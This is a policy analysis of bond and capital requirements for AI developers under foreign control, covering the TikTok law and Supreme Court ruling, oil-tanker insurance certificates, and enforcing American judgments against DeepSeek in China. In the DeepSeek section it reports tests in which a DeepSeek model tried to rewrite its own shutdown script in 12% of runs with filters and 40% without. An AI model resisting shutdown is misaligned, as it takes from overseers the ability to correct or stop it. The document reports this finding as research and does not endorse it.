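The 20% figure resembles the threshold in a 1927 law that refused radio licences to companies whose shares were one-fifth foreign-owned, but that law applied to investors from every country.

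Congress took the TikTok law's list of countries from a law on military purchases of magnets and tungsten, now in the U.S. Code (2022). Other rules use different lists.

| Rule | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| TikTok law | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Justice Department rule on bulk personal data | The same four, Cuba and Venezuela |
| Commerce Department rule on communications technology | The same four, Cuba and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro |
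| Commerce Department chip rule of November 2026 | A group of 22 countries, including the first four, and Macau |

China is the only country on any of these lists with developers near the frontier, so the choice of list matters less for AI than who can change it. Only Congress can change the TikTok list. The Commerce Secretary can revise the communications list at any time, with immediate effect, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. If a capital rule used the communications list, a developer's requirement could rise from $10 billion to $15 billion overnight, so the rule would need to allow time to raise the money.

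### What the Supreme Court decided

The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains that the justices considered only whether the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A law that targets speech for its content usually fails, because the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, under which it must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

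The government argued that China could use TikTok to collect Americans' personal data and to secretly alter what they saw. The Supreme Court, in *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025), relied on the first argument. Preventing data collection has nothing to do with what anyone says on TikTok, so the justices treated the law as content neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. They did not require proof that China had already used TikTok to collect data. Chinese law lets Beijing demand a company's data, and China had collected data on Americans for years, so Congress could reasonably infer that it might do so again.

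The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to the law, which regulates who controls a company. They also did not decide whether the fear of secret manipulation was a content-based reason for the law. Justice Gorsuch was sceptical of that argument, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The court called its holding narrow, and a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

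If Congress justified a bond by the danger of a Chinese chatbot spreading propaganda, it would raise a question that the justices avoided. The data argument would not help either, since a bond does not protect data. The obvious alternative justification is that victims are less likely to collect damages from a developer under Chinese control.

### What happened to TikTok

TikTok went offline for less than a day in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to penalise its suppliers. The act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but Trump granted five, of 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days, according to a lawsuit described in Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority*.

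In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, together hold 45%, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the limit. The act adds Chinese stakes together, so another Chinese investor with 0.1% would bring the total to 20%.

Two investors in TikTok's competitors sued in March 2026, arguing that ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, although the act forbids cooperation on it (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, 2026). The Justice Department replied in June that they had sued too late and had not suffered the kind of injury required to sue (Foretek, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*, 2026).

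An AI bond would be at least as easy for a president to waive. No one would know whom it would compensate until an accident happened, so those people could hardly show an injury beforehand. The credit-for-reinsurance rules avoid this problem because American insurers have their own reason to insist on the collateral.

### Justifying a higher requirement

Suppose Congress required $10 billion of security from most developers and $15 billion from those under Chinese control. The main objection would be that this denied Chinese-controlled companies equal protection. TikTok made a similar argument, and the D.C. Circuit asked whether the difference in treatment suitably furthered an appropriate government interest. For ordinary economic rules, such as a capital requirement, courts usually ask only whether a distinction is rational. Congress would therefore probably need only a reasonable belief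 that Chinese-controlled developers are harder to collect from, and would not have to show that the difference was worth $5 billion.

An agency would have a harder time than Congress. The judge who struck down the shrimp bond in 2009 found that Customs had acted arbitrarily, and the rule against arbitrary action applies to agencies but not to Congress. If Congress left the amount to the Commerce Department, officials would have to explain, with evidence, why they chose $15 billion instead of $11 billion.

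The president probably could not impose the requirement alone. In 2020 two federal courts blocked President Trump's first attempt to shut out TikTok because it exceeded his emergency powers.

Free speech claims could make a bond requirement harder to defend. Federal appeals courts have held that computer source code can be protected speech, but the law on AI models is unsettled. American users could argue, as TikTok's users did, that a bond too large for a developer to post amounts to a ban on something they use to speak and learn. The government would then probably have to meet the intermediate test. The purpose of the requirement, compensating victims, is unrelated to speech, but the government would also have to justify the size of the bond. Accepting letters of credit, insurance or a guarantee from a solvent American company would help the government's case, because a developer could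 then comply without tying up $15 billion.

The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named party without a trial, and a law that named DeepSeek could be challenged as one. The D.C. Circuit assumed that this ban protects companies but held that the TikTok law was preventive rather than punitive, partly because TikTok could return to the market at any time by ending Chinese control. Courts also ask whether a burden is so disproportionate that it contradicts the law's stated purpose. A $500 billion bond for DeepSeek alone would look much more like punishment than a $15 billion bond for every developer under Chinese control.

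### What a foreign company can claim

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that officials should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The same court held in 1999 that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no such right.

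A Chinese developer that served Americans entirely from Hangzhou could therefore claim few constitutional protections, while its California subsidiary could demand notice and a hearing. The developer itself would probably gain protection too if it deposited $10 billion in a New York bank, because it would then have property in the United States and officials would have to follow a fair procedure to seize the money.

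Congress can also grant procedural rights by statute. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, companies that officials propose to exclude from federal purchasing have 30 days to respond, and can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of an order. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* reports that the first order was issued against a Swiss cybersecurity company in September 2025. A capital rule could use the same procedure for developers that dispute a finding of foreign control.

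### Companies and people

In American discrimination law, "national origin" means the country that a person or their ancestors came from. Courts almost always strike down government rules that disadvantage people for it. A rule about who controls a company is different, but a careless definition could make it discriminate by national origin.

If regulators treated an American citizen's California AI company as Chinese because she was born in Shanghai, they would be discriminating by national origin. The TikTok definition avoids this because it depends on where foreign individuals live. It would not count a Chinese citizen who had settled in California either. The third test, direction or control, is riskier because officials might treat a founder's relatives or ancestry as evidence of control. They should have to point to specific evidence, such as a voting agreement or a contract with a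 Chinese state fund.

### Why states have less room

State governments must also stay out of foreign policy. Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck the law down because Congress had adopted its own sanctions and given the president control over them. California required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Nazi period. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the court struck down this requirement too, by five votes to four, because it interfered with the president's agreements on compensation for Holocaust victims.

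The foreign commerce doctrine also bars states from discriminating against foreign trade, or undermining a uniform national policy on it, unless Congress permits them to. In 1992 the Supreme Court struck down an Iowa tax that treated dividends from foreign subsidiaries worse than dividends from American ones.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act protects state insurance rules from this doctrine, which is probably one reason states could demand full collateral from foreign reinsurers for so long. But in *Garamendi* the Supreme Court refused to read the act as letting states interfere with foreign policy. The old reinsurance rule also treated a Swiss firm and a Chinese one alike, so it was much less of a diplomatic statement than a rule aimed at one country would be.

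Montana tried an origin-based rule when it banned TikTok in 2023. A federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect, partly because it intruded on foreign affairs. If New York required Chinese developers to hold $15 billion and others to hold $10 billion, the rule would face the same objection, especially while the United States and China are holding talks on AI. A uniform $10 billion requirement would be much safer. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld a California tax method that applied to American and foreign companies alike, even though foreign governments had protested.

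### Measures against Chinese models

The federal and state measures in the table restrict purchases, use on government devices and access to chips, but none requires a Chinese developer to hold money.

| Date | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| 28 January 2025 | The Pentagon's network agency begins blocking DeepSeek. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also bar it from their devices |
| Early 2025 | Texas, New York and Virginia ban it on state government devices |
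| 8 June 2026 | The Department of War adds Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies |
| 24 July 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek and stop buying it |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips |

NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* lists the early federal bans. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* adds Tennessee to the states with bans. The military list mainly affects Pentagon contracts (Holland & Knight, 2026).

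DHS published its order only on 20 October. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, and federal contractors who find one must report it within three business days (Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026). Parallel orders for the military and intelligence agencies are narrower (Crowell & Moring, *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and threatened "all necessary measures" (The Korea Times, *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*, 2026).

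Some of the reasons DHS gave, such as the servers in China, are specific to DeepSeek's home country. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that others, such as the personal data that users hand over, could also apply to American models. American developers can be excluded too. In September 2026, a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic's models on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

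The Trump administration has considered going further. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* describes proposals to put Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list and to impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host their models. Host liability would come closest to a financial responsibility requirement, because victims could collect from the hosts' assets in the United States. But the OpenAI strategist Dean Ball has raised the risk that start-ups might turn to less careful providers if large cloud companies stopped offering Chinese models.

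### Four companies that are hard to place

Different tests of origin can be tried on four hypothetical companies.

- **The Singapore firm.** Its Chinese founders moved themselves, the headquarters and the registration to Singapore. Nobody in China owns shares, but 50 engineers still work in Hangzhou.
- **The French developer.** Its French founders hold most of the votes. Two Chinese funds own 12% and 9%.
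- **The American developer.** State funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar own a quarter of it.
- **The American product.** A Texas company sells an assistant built on DeepSeek's open weights.

| Test | Singapore firm | French developer | American developer | American product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place of registration | No | No | No | No |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent (chip rule) | No | No | No | No |
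| Control (TikTok law) | Only if someone in China directs it | Yes, at 21% | No | No |
| Ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction (communications rule) | Probably, through the Hangzhou office | Possibly | No | Possibly, because DeepSeek developed the model |
| Products built with DeepSeek (DHS order) | No | No | No | Yes, in civilian agencies |

The communications rule is the widest because it covers technology "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied" by people under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. It therefore applies to companies that have formally left China but kept their engineers there. The TikTok test applies to the French developer, even though its assets are in France and French courts might well enforce an American judgment.

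No Gulf monarchy is on any of the lists, so the American developer passes every test. Congress could write a rule about ownership by any foreign government, but it would also cover the TikTok venture, which an Abu Dhabi fund helped save from the 2024 law. A Gulf shareholder also does not make it harder to collect from a company that keeps its money in California.

A test based on the origin of the technology would have the widest effect. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A capital rule for everything built on them would apply to thousands of small companies, many already within reach of American courts. The rule would also be hard to enforce if a company removed the model's name and trained it further.

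Some of these tests are much easier to avoid than others. Registering in another country takes paperwork, and moving a headquarters means moving managers. The French developer could fall outside the TikTok law's definition if one fund sold 2% of the company. Giving up control is harder. The TikTok joint venture came 21 months after the law passed, Chinese export restrictions made a sale more difficult, and critics still say ByteDance controls the part that matters.

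The November chip rule requires sellers and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A capital rule would need similar checks, because the Singapore firm's founders might hold their shares on behalf of someone in Beijing. It would also need a timing rule to stop a developer from restructuring after an accident to lower its requirement.

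A simpler financial rule would depend on how much money a developer keeps within reach of American courts. The French developer could satisfy an ownership test by selling a few shares, without helping the victims of the power-grid attack. An asset test would require it to move money to where the victims could collect it.

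## Oil tankers: one certificate for every flag

American oil-spill law applies the same financial requirement to foreign and domestic tankers. The operators of a Greek-owned tanker under the Liberian flag and an American tanker of the same size must each prove that they can pay the same amount for a spill, and the Coast Guard can turn either ship away if its operator has no proof. Congress created the rule in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil.

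### What a ship must show

The rule covers almost any ship over 300 gross tons that uses American ports or waters, and tankers over 100 gross tons, according to the U.S. Code's *Financial responsibility*. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight.) Owners and operators are strictly liable for clean-up costs and damage, normally up to a limit based on tonnage. Before the ship arrives, its operator needs a Coast Guard certificate of financial responsibility showing that someone can pay up to that limit.

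The U.S. Coast Guard's *33 CFR Part 138* gives the current rates. They produce these amounts for a ship of 60,000 gross tons.

| Type of ship | Oil, per gross ton | Oil, $ million | Hazardous substances, $ million | Total, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double-hulled tanker | $2,500 | 150 | 18 | 168 |
| Single-hulled tanker | $4,000 | 240 | 18 | 258 |
| Cargo ship | $1,300 | 78 | 18 | 96 |

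A separate law sets the amount for hazardous substances, $300 per gross ton. If the double-hulled tanker spilled only oil, its guarantor would owe at most $150 million.

This formula needs only the ship's tonnage, which its papers already state, whereas the launch rule needs an estimate of probability. A second hull, a precaution that inspectors can easily see, cuts the oil amount by more than a third. The closest measure for an AI model would be training compute, with a discount for a safeguard that an outsider could verify. The U.S. Coast Guard must also raise the limits with inflation, and last did so in December 2022 with the rule *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits*. The launch rule's $3 million per casualty, by contrast, has not changed since the 1980s.

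Tonnage is a poor guide to the worst case, though. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the Alaskan clean-up, but a single-hulled tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez, about 95,000 gross tons, would have an oil-spill liability limit of $380 million today. An owner can lose the limit, for example through gross negligence, but the guarantor still owes only the amount it guaranteed.

### Forms of proof

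Most operators use insurance. Up to four insurers can share a guarantee, each taking a percentage, but the Coast Guard doesn't allow layered cover, in which one insurer pays only after another's cover has run out. A parent or affiliate can also guarantee the operator, or the operator can insure itself. The Coast Guard stopped listing surety bonds as a standard method in the Federal Register's *Financial Responsibility-Vessels; Superseded Pollution Funds* (2021) because shipowners had rarely used them, but an operator can still ask to post one.

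The rule is harder on foreign operators that self-insure. Their net worth must at least equal the required amount, and the Coast Guard counts only assets in the United States but subtracts debts anywhere in the world. A Greek company with $2 billion of ships and cash, $300 million of it in America, and $500 million of debt would have a net worth of minus $200 million. An American company with the same accounts and all its assets at home would have $1.5 billion. Operators that self-insure must also pass a similar test for working capital, which is short-term assets minus short-term debts. The French AI developer with $15 billion in Paris would fail such a test, but it could still qualify through an insurer, if one would cover it.

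An operator that insures itself needs to cover only the ship with the highest liability limit, however many ships it owns. That is reasonable for tankers, which seldom have serious accidents on the same day, but an AI developer's models may all share a flaw that makes them fail at the same time.

### Suing the guarantor

Many tankers belong to companies that own nothing else. If the 60,000-ton tanker sinks, its owner may have no assets left to pay victims, and shipowners' insurers traditionally reimburse an owner only after it has paid. The 1990 act solves this with direct action, which lets victims claim from the guarantor without first suing the owner.

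The guarantor can refuse to pay in only a few cases, such as when the owner caused the spill through wilful misconduct or the claims exceed the guarantee. It cannot use the owner's lies as a reason to refuse. The president of an American pollution insurer gave an example at a 1996 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility* (1997). A customer might pay $100 or $200 to insure what it said was a deck barge. If the barge turned out to be full of oil and broke in half, the insurer would owe $10 million.

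He called this "flatly wrong", since honest customers end up paying for the liars. The Coast Guard replied that victims could not rely on a guarantee that depended on the owner's honesty. The same reasoning would apply to AI, because if a developer understated what its model could do, an insurer would have had a far better chance of finding out than someone who lost power in a blackout.

Both the operator and the guarantor must also name a US agent to accept lawsuits and claims. If the agent disappears, victims can serve the Coast Guard office that runs the programme instead, so a foreign owner cannot delay a case by being hard to find. The requirement is modest, however. Before the hearing, the committee's staff could not find an American contact for the two main guarantors, both based in Bermuda, although each had appointed an agent. The staff reached their head offices, but both companies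 declined to testify.

A foreign insurer's agent accepts legal papers on its behalf but is not responsible for its debts, and the Coast Guard does not require the insurer to keep assets in the United States. Instead, the Coast Guard reviews the insurer's finances every year and can withdraw its approval. That threat matters because the insurer could lose other customers.

### The insurers' refusal

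The Coast Guard proposed its rule in September 1991 and received over 300 letters, according to its *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1996). Insurers in America and abroad said they would not issue the guarantees (MarineLink, 1991). So did the protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutual insurers owned by shipowners that cover most large ships (Oil & Gas Journal, *Coast Guard Unveils Tanker Insurance Rules*). The clubs feared that direct action would expose them to unlimited liability. The Coast Guard answered that the act capped what a guarantor could owe (MarineLink, *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda*).

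The rule was to apply to tankers from 28 December 1994. That month 22 oil executives asked President Clinton for a delay because many tanker owners "cannot today obtain the necessary insurance", according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Delay Sought for Spill Insurance Rule* (1994).

The deadline passed without serious disruption, and a spokesman for the shipping industry conceded at the hearing that there had been "no train wreck". Two new Bermuda companies, Shoreline and First Line, sold the guarantees that the clubs would not, and by 1996 more than half of the tankers that needed an American certificate relied on them. The board of one club, West of England, still refused to become a guarantor but told its managers to help members join the independent schemes (*OPA 90*, 1994). The Coast Guard had forecast a worst-case cost of $450 million a year, and the actual figure was about $70 million.

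Certificates were briefly so scarce that a tanker with one earned a premium of about $120,000 on a voyage from the Persian Gulf to the United States, according to a press report on Shoreline's website. In 1996 the managers of several clubs, including those of the Norwegian insurer Gard, helped to create a third Bermuda guarantor, SIGCo, with capital of $25 million and a structure that protected the clubs' own assets from direct action. SIGCo is still in business, and in *Changes to the Processing of Urgent Applications* (2026) it warned shipowners that the Coast Guard would stop fast-tracking last-minute applications from 30 March.

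A company with $25 million could back guarantees worth far more because it expected to pay very rarely. Shoreline and First Line accepted only ships that already had P&I cover, which typically paid up to $500 million for pollution. They also bought reinsurance, and would have to pay only if the ship's P&I club refused. Most of the money was therefore available before the rule, and the new companies added the legal guarantee that was missing. AI developers lack the underlying cover as well, since insurers offer them at most a few hundred million dollars. The tanker episode is good evidence that an industry may exaggerate when it threatens to leave a market, but weak evidence that a mandate would produce billions of dollars of new cover.

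Insurers do sometimes refuse to provide guarantees. Alaska had its own direct-action rule, and small fuel distributors, barge lines and rural power companies there could buy pollution insurance but found no underwriter willing to accept the clause, according to a document from the Alaska Legislature. A few village fuel suppliers may have been too small a market to justify creating new companies, as the whole American oil trade had. A single state that demanded guarantees from AI developers would offer insurers a larger market than Alaska's fuel suppliers did, but a smaller one than the whole country.

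### Did victims gain anything?

Tanker owners told the committee they were paying for "phantom insurance" underneath the cover they already had. A manager who had worked on more than 100 spills said P&I clubs had always paid and he had never seen one of the new guarantors contribute. But many barges had no P&I cover. When one of them spilled oil off Rhode Island in January 1996, its guarantor quickly paid for the clean-up and opened a claims office. The certificates seem to have mattered most for owners least likely to buy good insurance voluntarily, as the judgment-proof model would predict.

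The certificates cost some companies more than others. OMI Petrolink, a Houston company that moved oil from large tankers to shore, had annual business of about $50 million and spent over $1 million on certificates in 1995. It blamed them for a large part of its losses that year. Its main competitor was partly owned by a foreign government and could insure itself, so it paid no premiums. The rule ignored nationality, but it favoured a large foreign company over a small American one. A flat security requirement for AI could similarly favour Alibaba over an American start-up.

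### The international system

Most other coastal countries use two treaties that the United States has not joined. Under the current versions, a tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit based on tonnage and must carry insurance, and victims can sue the insurer directly. Member countries accept one another's certificates. The limit for the 60,000-ton tanker is about $55 million, but a fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea covers damage above that, up to a total of somewhat under $300 million. Some countries belong to a further fund that raises the total to about $1 billion. The P&I clubs accept direct action under these treaties, which suggests that their real objection to the American rule was the risk of unlimited liability.

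The United States has its own fund, which pays when the responsible party doesn't. Its director said in 1996 that half the cases that drew on it were "mystery spills", in which the ship was unknown. AI would need a similar fund, because even if every developer had a guarantee, the victims of an attack couldn't collect on it if nobody could tell which model the attackers used.

### Insurance as a sanction

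The 2012 sanctions on Iranian oil worked through P&I insurance. Ships that lost their cover could not unload at most major terminals, so their owners stopped taking the oil, as CSIS describes. The ports did not have to change their rules or name Iran. Japan wanted to keep buying, so its government guaranteed the tankers. Insurers can also close a route without sanctions. On 5 March 2026, during the war with Iran, they withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz, and the financial risk kept shipowners away even if they could find willing crews.

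A certificate for AI developers could serve the same purpose even if the law treated every country alike. Whoever decides which guarantors qualify would hold most of the power. In its 2021 rule, the Coast Guard deliberately did not specify what evidence an insurer must provide, to keep its discretion. If only two or three companies guaranteed AI developers, American officials could shut out DeepSeek by forbidding those companies to cover it. The Chinese government might then offer its own guarantee, as Japan's did, and the law would have to specify whether a foreign government can be a guarantor. Published criteria for guarantors would make it harder to exclude a developer quietly.

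### A port for AI models

The tanker rule depends on the government's ability to stop ships at a point of entry. Oil has to come ashore, and a tanker is hard to hide. The Coast Guard can keep the ship out or hold it in port, and the government can seize it. A vessel worth tens of millions of dollars is also a kind of collateral.

A model can reach American users over the internet without passing through anything like a harbour, so regulators would have to rely on the companies between the developer and its users to ask for the certificate.

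| Point of entry | Who would ask for the certificate | What they could withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud hosts | Companies that run the model in American data centres | Computing power |
| App stores | Apple and Google | Downloads and updates |
| Payment systems | Card networks and banks | Subscriptions and usage fees |
| Enterprise contracts | Businesses and agencies that buy AI services | The contract |

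The TikTok law used the first two, but it is much less certain that any of them would restrict a model that people can download for free. None of them would give victims an asset that could be sold to compensate them, as a ship can be, so the certificate would have to be backed by a solvent guarantor or a deposit.

Legal requirements are least necessary for enterprise contracts. CSIS notes that businesses in many industries already refuse suppliers that cannot prove they are insured. OMI Petrolink's customers insisted on ships with $700 million of pollution cover, more than four times what the Coast Guard would now require of the 60,000-ton tanker. But a hospital that demands insurance from an AI developer will mainly want cover for its own losses, and has little reason to pay more for a policy that also protects strangers.

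## DeepSeek: enforcing a requirement against a developer abroad

The tanker rule works because ships must enter port, but DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download them. The companies that operate its service are in China, so American victims who won a $5 billion judgment against DeepSeek might never collect anything. Most solutions to that problem also fail for copies of the models that other people run.

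### What DeepSeek publishes, and from where

DeepSeek has released eleven more models and updates since it announced R1 in January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). The latest, V4.1-Flash-1017, came out on 17 October 2026. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes it as having 552 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active at a time, and an MIT licence. The licence lets anyone use, change or resell the model almost without conditions. It also disclaims all liability, but the disclaimer does not bind a victim who never accepted the licence.

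DeepSeek also released its own software for running the models cheaply, and Brand and Lambert expect hosting companies to adopt it quickly. American cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, have offered DeepSeek models since early 2025. A host in Texas can therefore sell access to a DeepSeek model without DeepSeek receiving any money or knowing about it.

DeepSeek runs its own service from China. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) names a Hangzhou company as the provider, says it stores users' data in China, and lists a representative for the European Union and Britain. It names no DeepSeek company in the United States.

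The hosted service and the downloaded weights also carry different risks, because the weights do not include the filters on DeepSeek's servers. In tests by the research group Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for the hosted service and for the weights. Before releasing weights, it will test the model without filters for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the model matches the best closed models in any of these areas, DeepSeek will release the weights only if its analysis shows a margin of safety. DeepSeek judges its own compliance with the policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*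 (2026) reports that the policy sets conditions for future releases, so it does nothing about weights that people already have.

### What regulators have obtained

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to European privacy law. On 30 January the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Garante, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). The website still worked, and existing users could log in.

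Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the ban was still in force a year later. By then regulators in 13 European jurisdictions had opened investigations. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative only in late May 2025, after Greece took action. When Berlin's privacy commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app as illegal content, both refused. Her notices did not oblige them to remove it, whereas the TikTok law threatened app stores with very large penalties.

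South Korea did much better. DeepSeek admitted its failings there, suspended the service, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and returned within ten weeks. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) calls this pattern "selective engagement" and attributes it partly to enforcement power. The Korean regulator had previously ordered companies to destroy models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

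DeepSeek also cooperated with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which objected that users got no clear warning in Italian about invented answers. DeepSeek offered permanent banners in Italian and translated terms, and had 90 days to introduce them, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed the case without finding an infringement, as it did with Mistral.

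The difference in cost probably explains much of this. A banner costs almost nothing, while moving European users' data out of China would mean rebuilding part of the service. A financial responsibility requirement would be much closer to the second demand. Governments can more easily control their own purchases, but doing so does not secure money for victims. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices and that the Czech Republic barred its public administration from using the company's services.

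### Collecting a $5 billion judgment

Suppose attackers use a DeepSeek model to cause a blackout in the United States, and the victims sue for $3 billion in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages.

Plaintiffs first need a court with jurisdiction over DeepSeek, which usually means the company must have directed its business towards the place where they sue. This should be fairly easy to show if the attackers used an American account on DeepSeek's paid service. If they downloaded the weights from a public website, DeepSeek has a better defence. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that New Jersey could not hear a claim against a British manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there, because the company had sold through a distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. Congress could help by writing a federal rule on jurisdiction. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave American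 courts jurisdiction over Palestinian organisations with few ties to the country.

The victims must then deliver the court papers to DeepSeek. Under a treaty that both China and the United States have joined, requests to serve documents in China go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take a year or more. China does not accept service by post, though some American judges allow service by email. If no certificate of delivery arrives after six months, an American judge may proceed without one and can enter a default judgment if DeepSeek does not appear.

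These shortcuts can make the judgment unenforceable in China. Chambers' *Enforcement of Judgments 2025* (2025) explains that Chinese courts examine default judgments and informal service closely. A Chinese court also refused to recognise a New Zealand judgment because a related case was pending in China. DeepSeek could try to block recognition in the same way by suing first in Hangzhou for a declaration that it owed nothing.

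The remaining conditions are easier to meet than they used to be. China and the United States have no treaty on recognising each other's judgments, so a Chinese court asks whether there is reciprocity. Since 2022 the Supreme People's Court has accepted three forms of it, one of which exists if the foreign country's law would allow its courts to recognise a Chinese judgment, even if they have never done so. The law of most American states meets that standard, though the outcome also depends on how American judges apply the law. In 2021 a New York judge refused to enforce a Chinese judgment because she thought China's courts lacked due process, but an appeal court reversed her decision the next year.

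Harris Sliwoski's *Enforcing U.S. Judgments in China* says lawyers' standard advice used to be "don't bother", but that this advice is outdated. According to ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025), a court in Wuxi that year enforced a 2016 California judgment, which it had refused to enforce in 2017 because the judgment was not yet final. Han Kun Law Offices won recognition of a Delaware award of more than $44 million for securities fraud after seven years of proceedings in China. China Justice Observer's *The Third Time! Chinese Court Recognizes U.S. Judgment* (2022) had already counted three American money judgments enforced there, although both cases have been called the first of their kind.

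China's courts recognised and enforced 972 foreign judgments in 2025, according to Supreme People's Court figures in JTN (2026), though many were probably divorces. None of these figures is much help in predicting whether a Chinese court would enforce a $5 billion award, which would be 68 times the size of the Wuxi judgment and against one of China's best-known technology companies. Chinese law lets a court refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that harms the country's sovereignty, security or public interest.

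Chinese courts would almost certainly not enforce an American award of punitive damages. A Guangzhou court recognised American judgments but refused to enforce the punitive part (Chambers). Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses would therefore have little effect on a developer whose assets are in China, because a near miss would also leave hardly any compensatory damages to collect.

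The victims have to succeed at every step, even if each one looks passable. Suppose they have an even chance at each of four points: the American court has jurisdiction, the Chinese court accepts how they served the papers, the Chinese court sees no conflict with public policy, and DeepSeek still has $3 billion to pay them. They then have a one in 16 chance of collecting that $3 billion, so their $5 billion judgment is worth about $190 million, before accounting for lawyers' fees and perhaps a decade of waiting.

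### The Hague Convention and assets in other countries

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 commits its members to recognise one another's civil judgments without reconsidering the merits. It took effect in 2023 between Ukraine and the European Union (except Denmark). Uruguay joined in 2024 and Britain on 1 July 2025, and a few smaller European countries have also joined. The United States has signed but not ratified it. China had not joined by April 2026, according to *Cross-border disputes* (Ng, 2026).

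Even if both countries joined, the convention might not help the blackout victims. For harm outside a contract, it covers death, injury and damage to physical property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. DeepSeek would argue that the act was releasing the model, which it did from Hangzhou. Much of the damage from a blackout is lost business, which the convention does not cover unless another ground applies.

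The victims could look for DeepSeek's assets elsewhere. English courts enforce an American judgment only if the defendant was present in the United States when the case began or agreed to the court's authority, and courts in Hong Kong and Singapore follow similar rules. Courts in all three places would normally refuse to enforce a default judgment against a company that met neither condition.

In the United States, a court could seize money that customers owed DeepSeek for using its models. This would work only once, because the company would then stop selling there. The app would yield little, since its privacy policy indicates that it does not collect payment data. A judge could probably also order the transfer of DeepSeek's main web address, because an American company runs the .com registry. This would disrupt the service but raise little money. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek is a separate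 company, so victims would need a further legal ground to collect from it.

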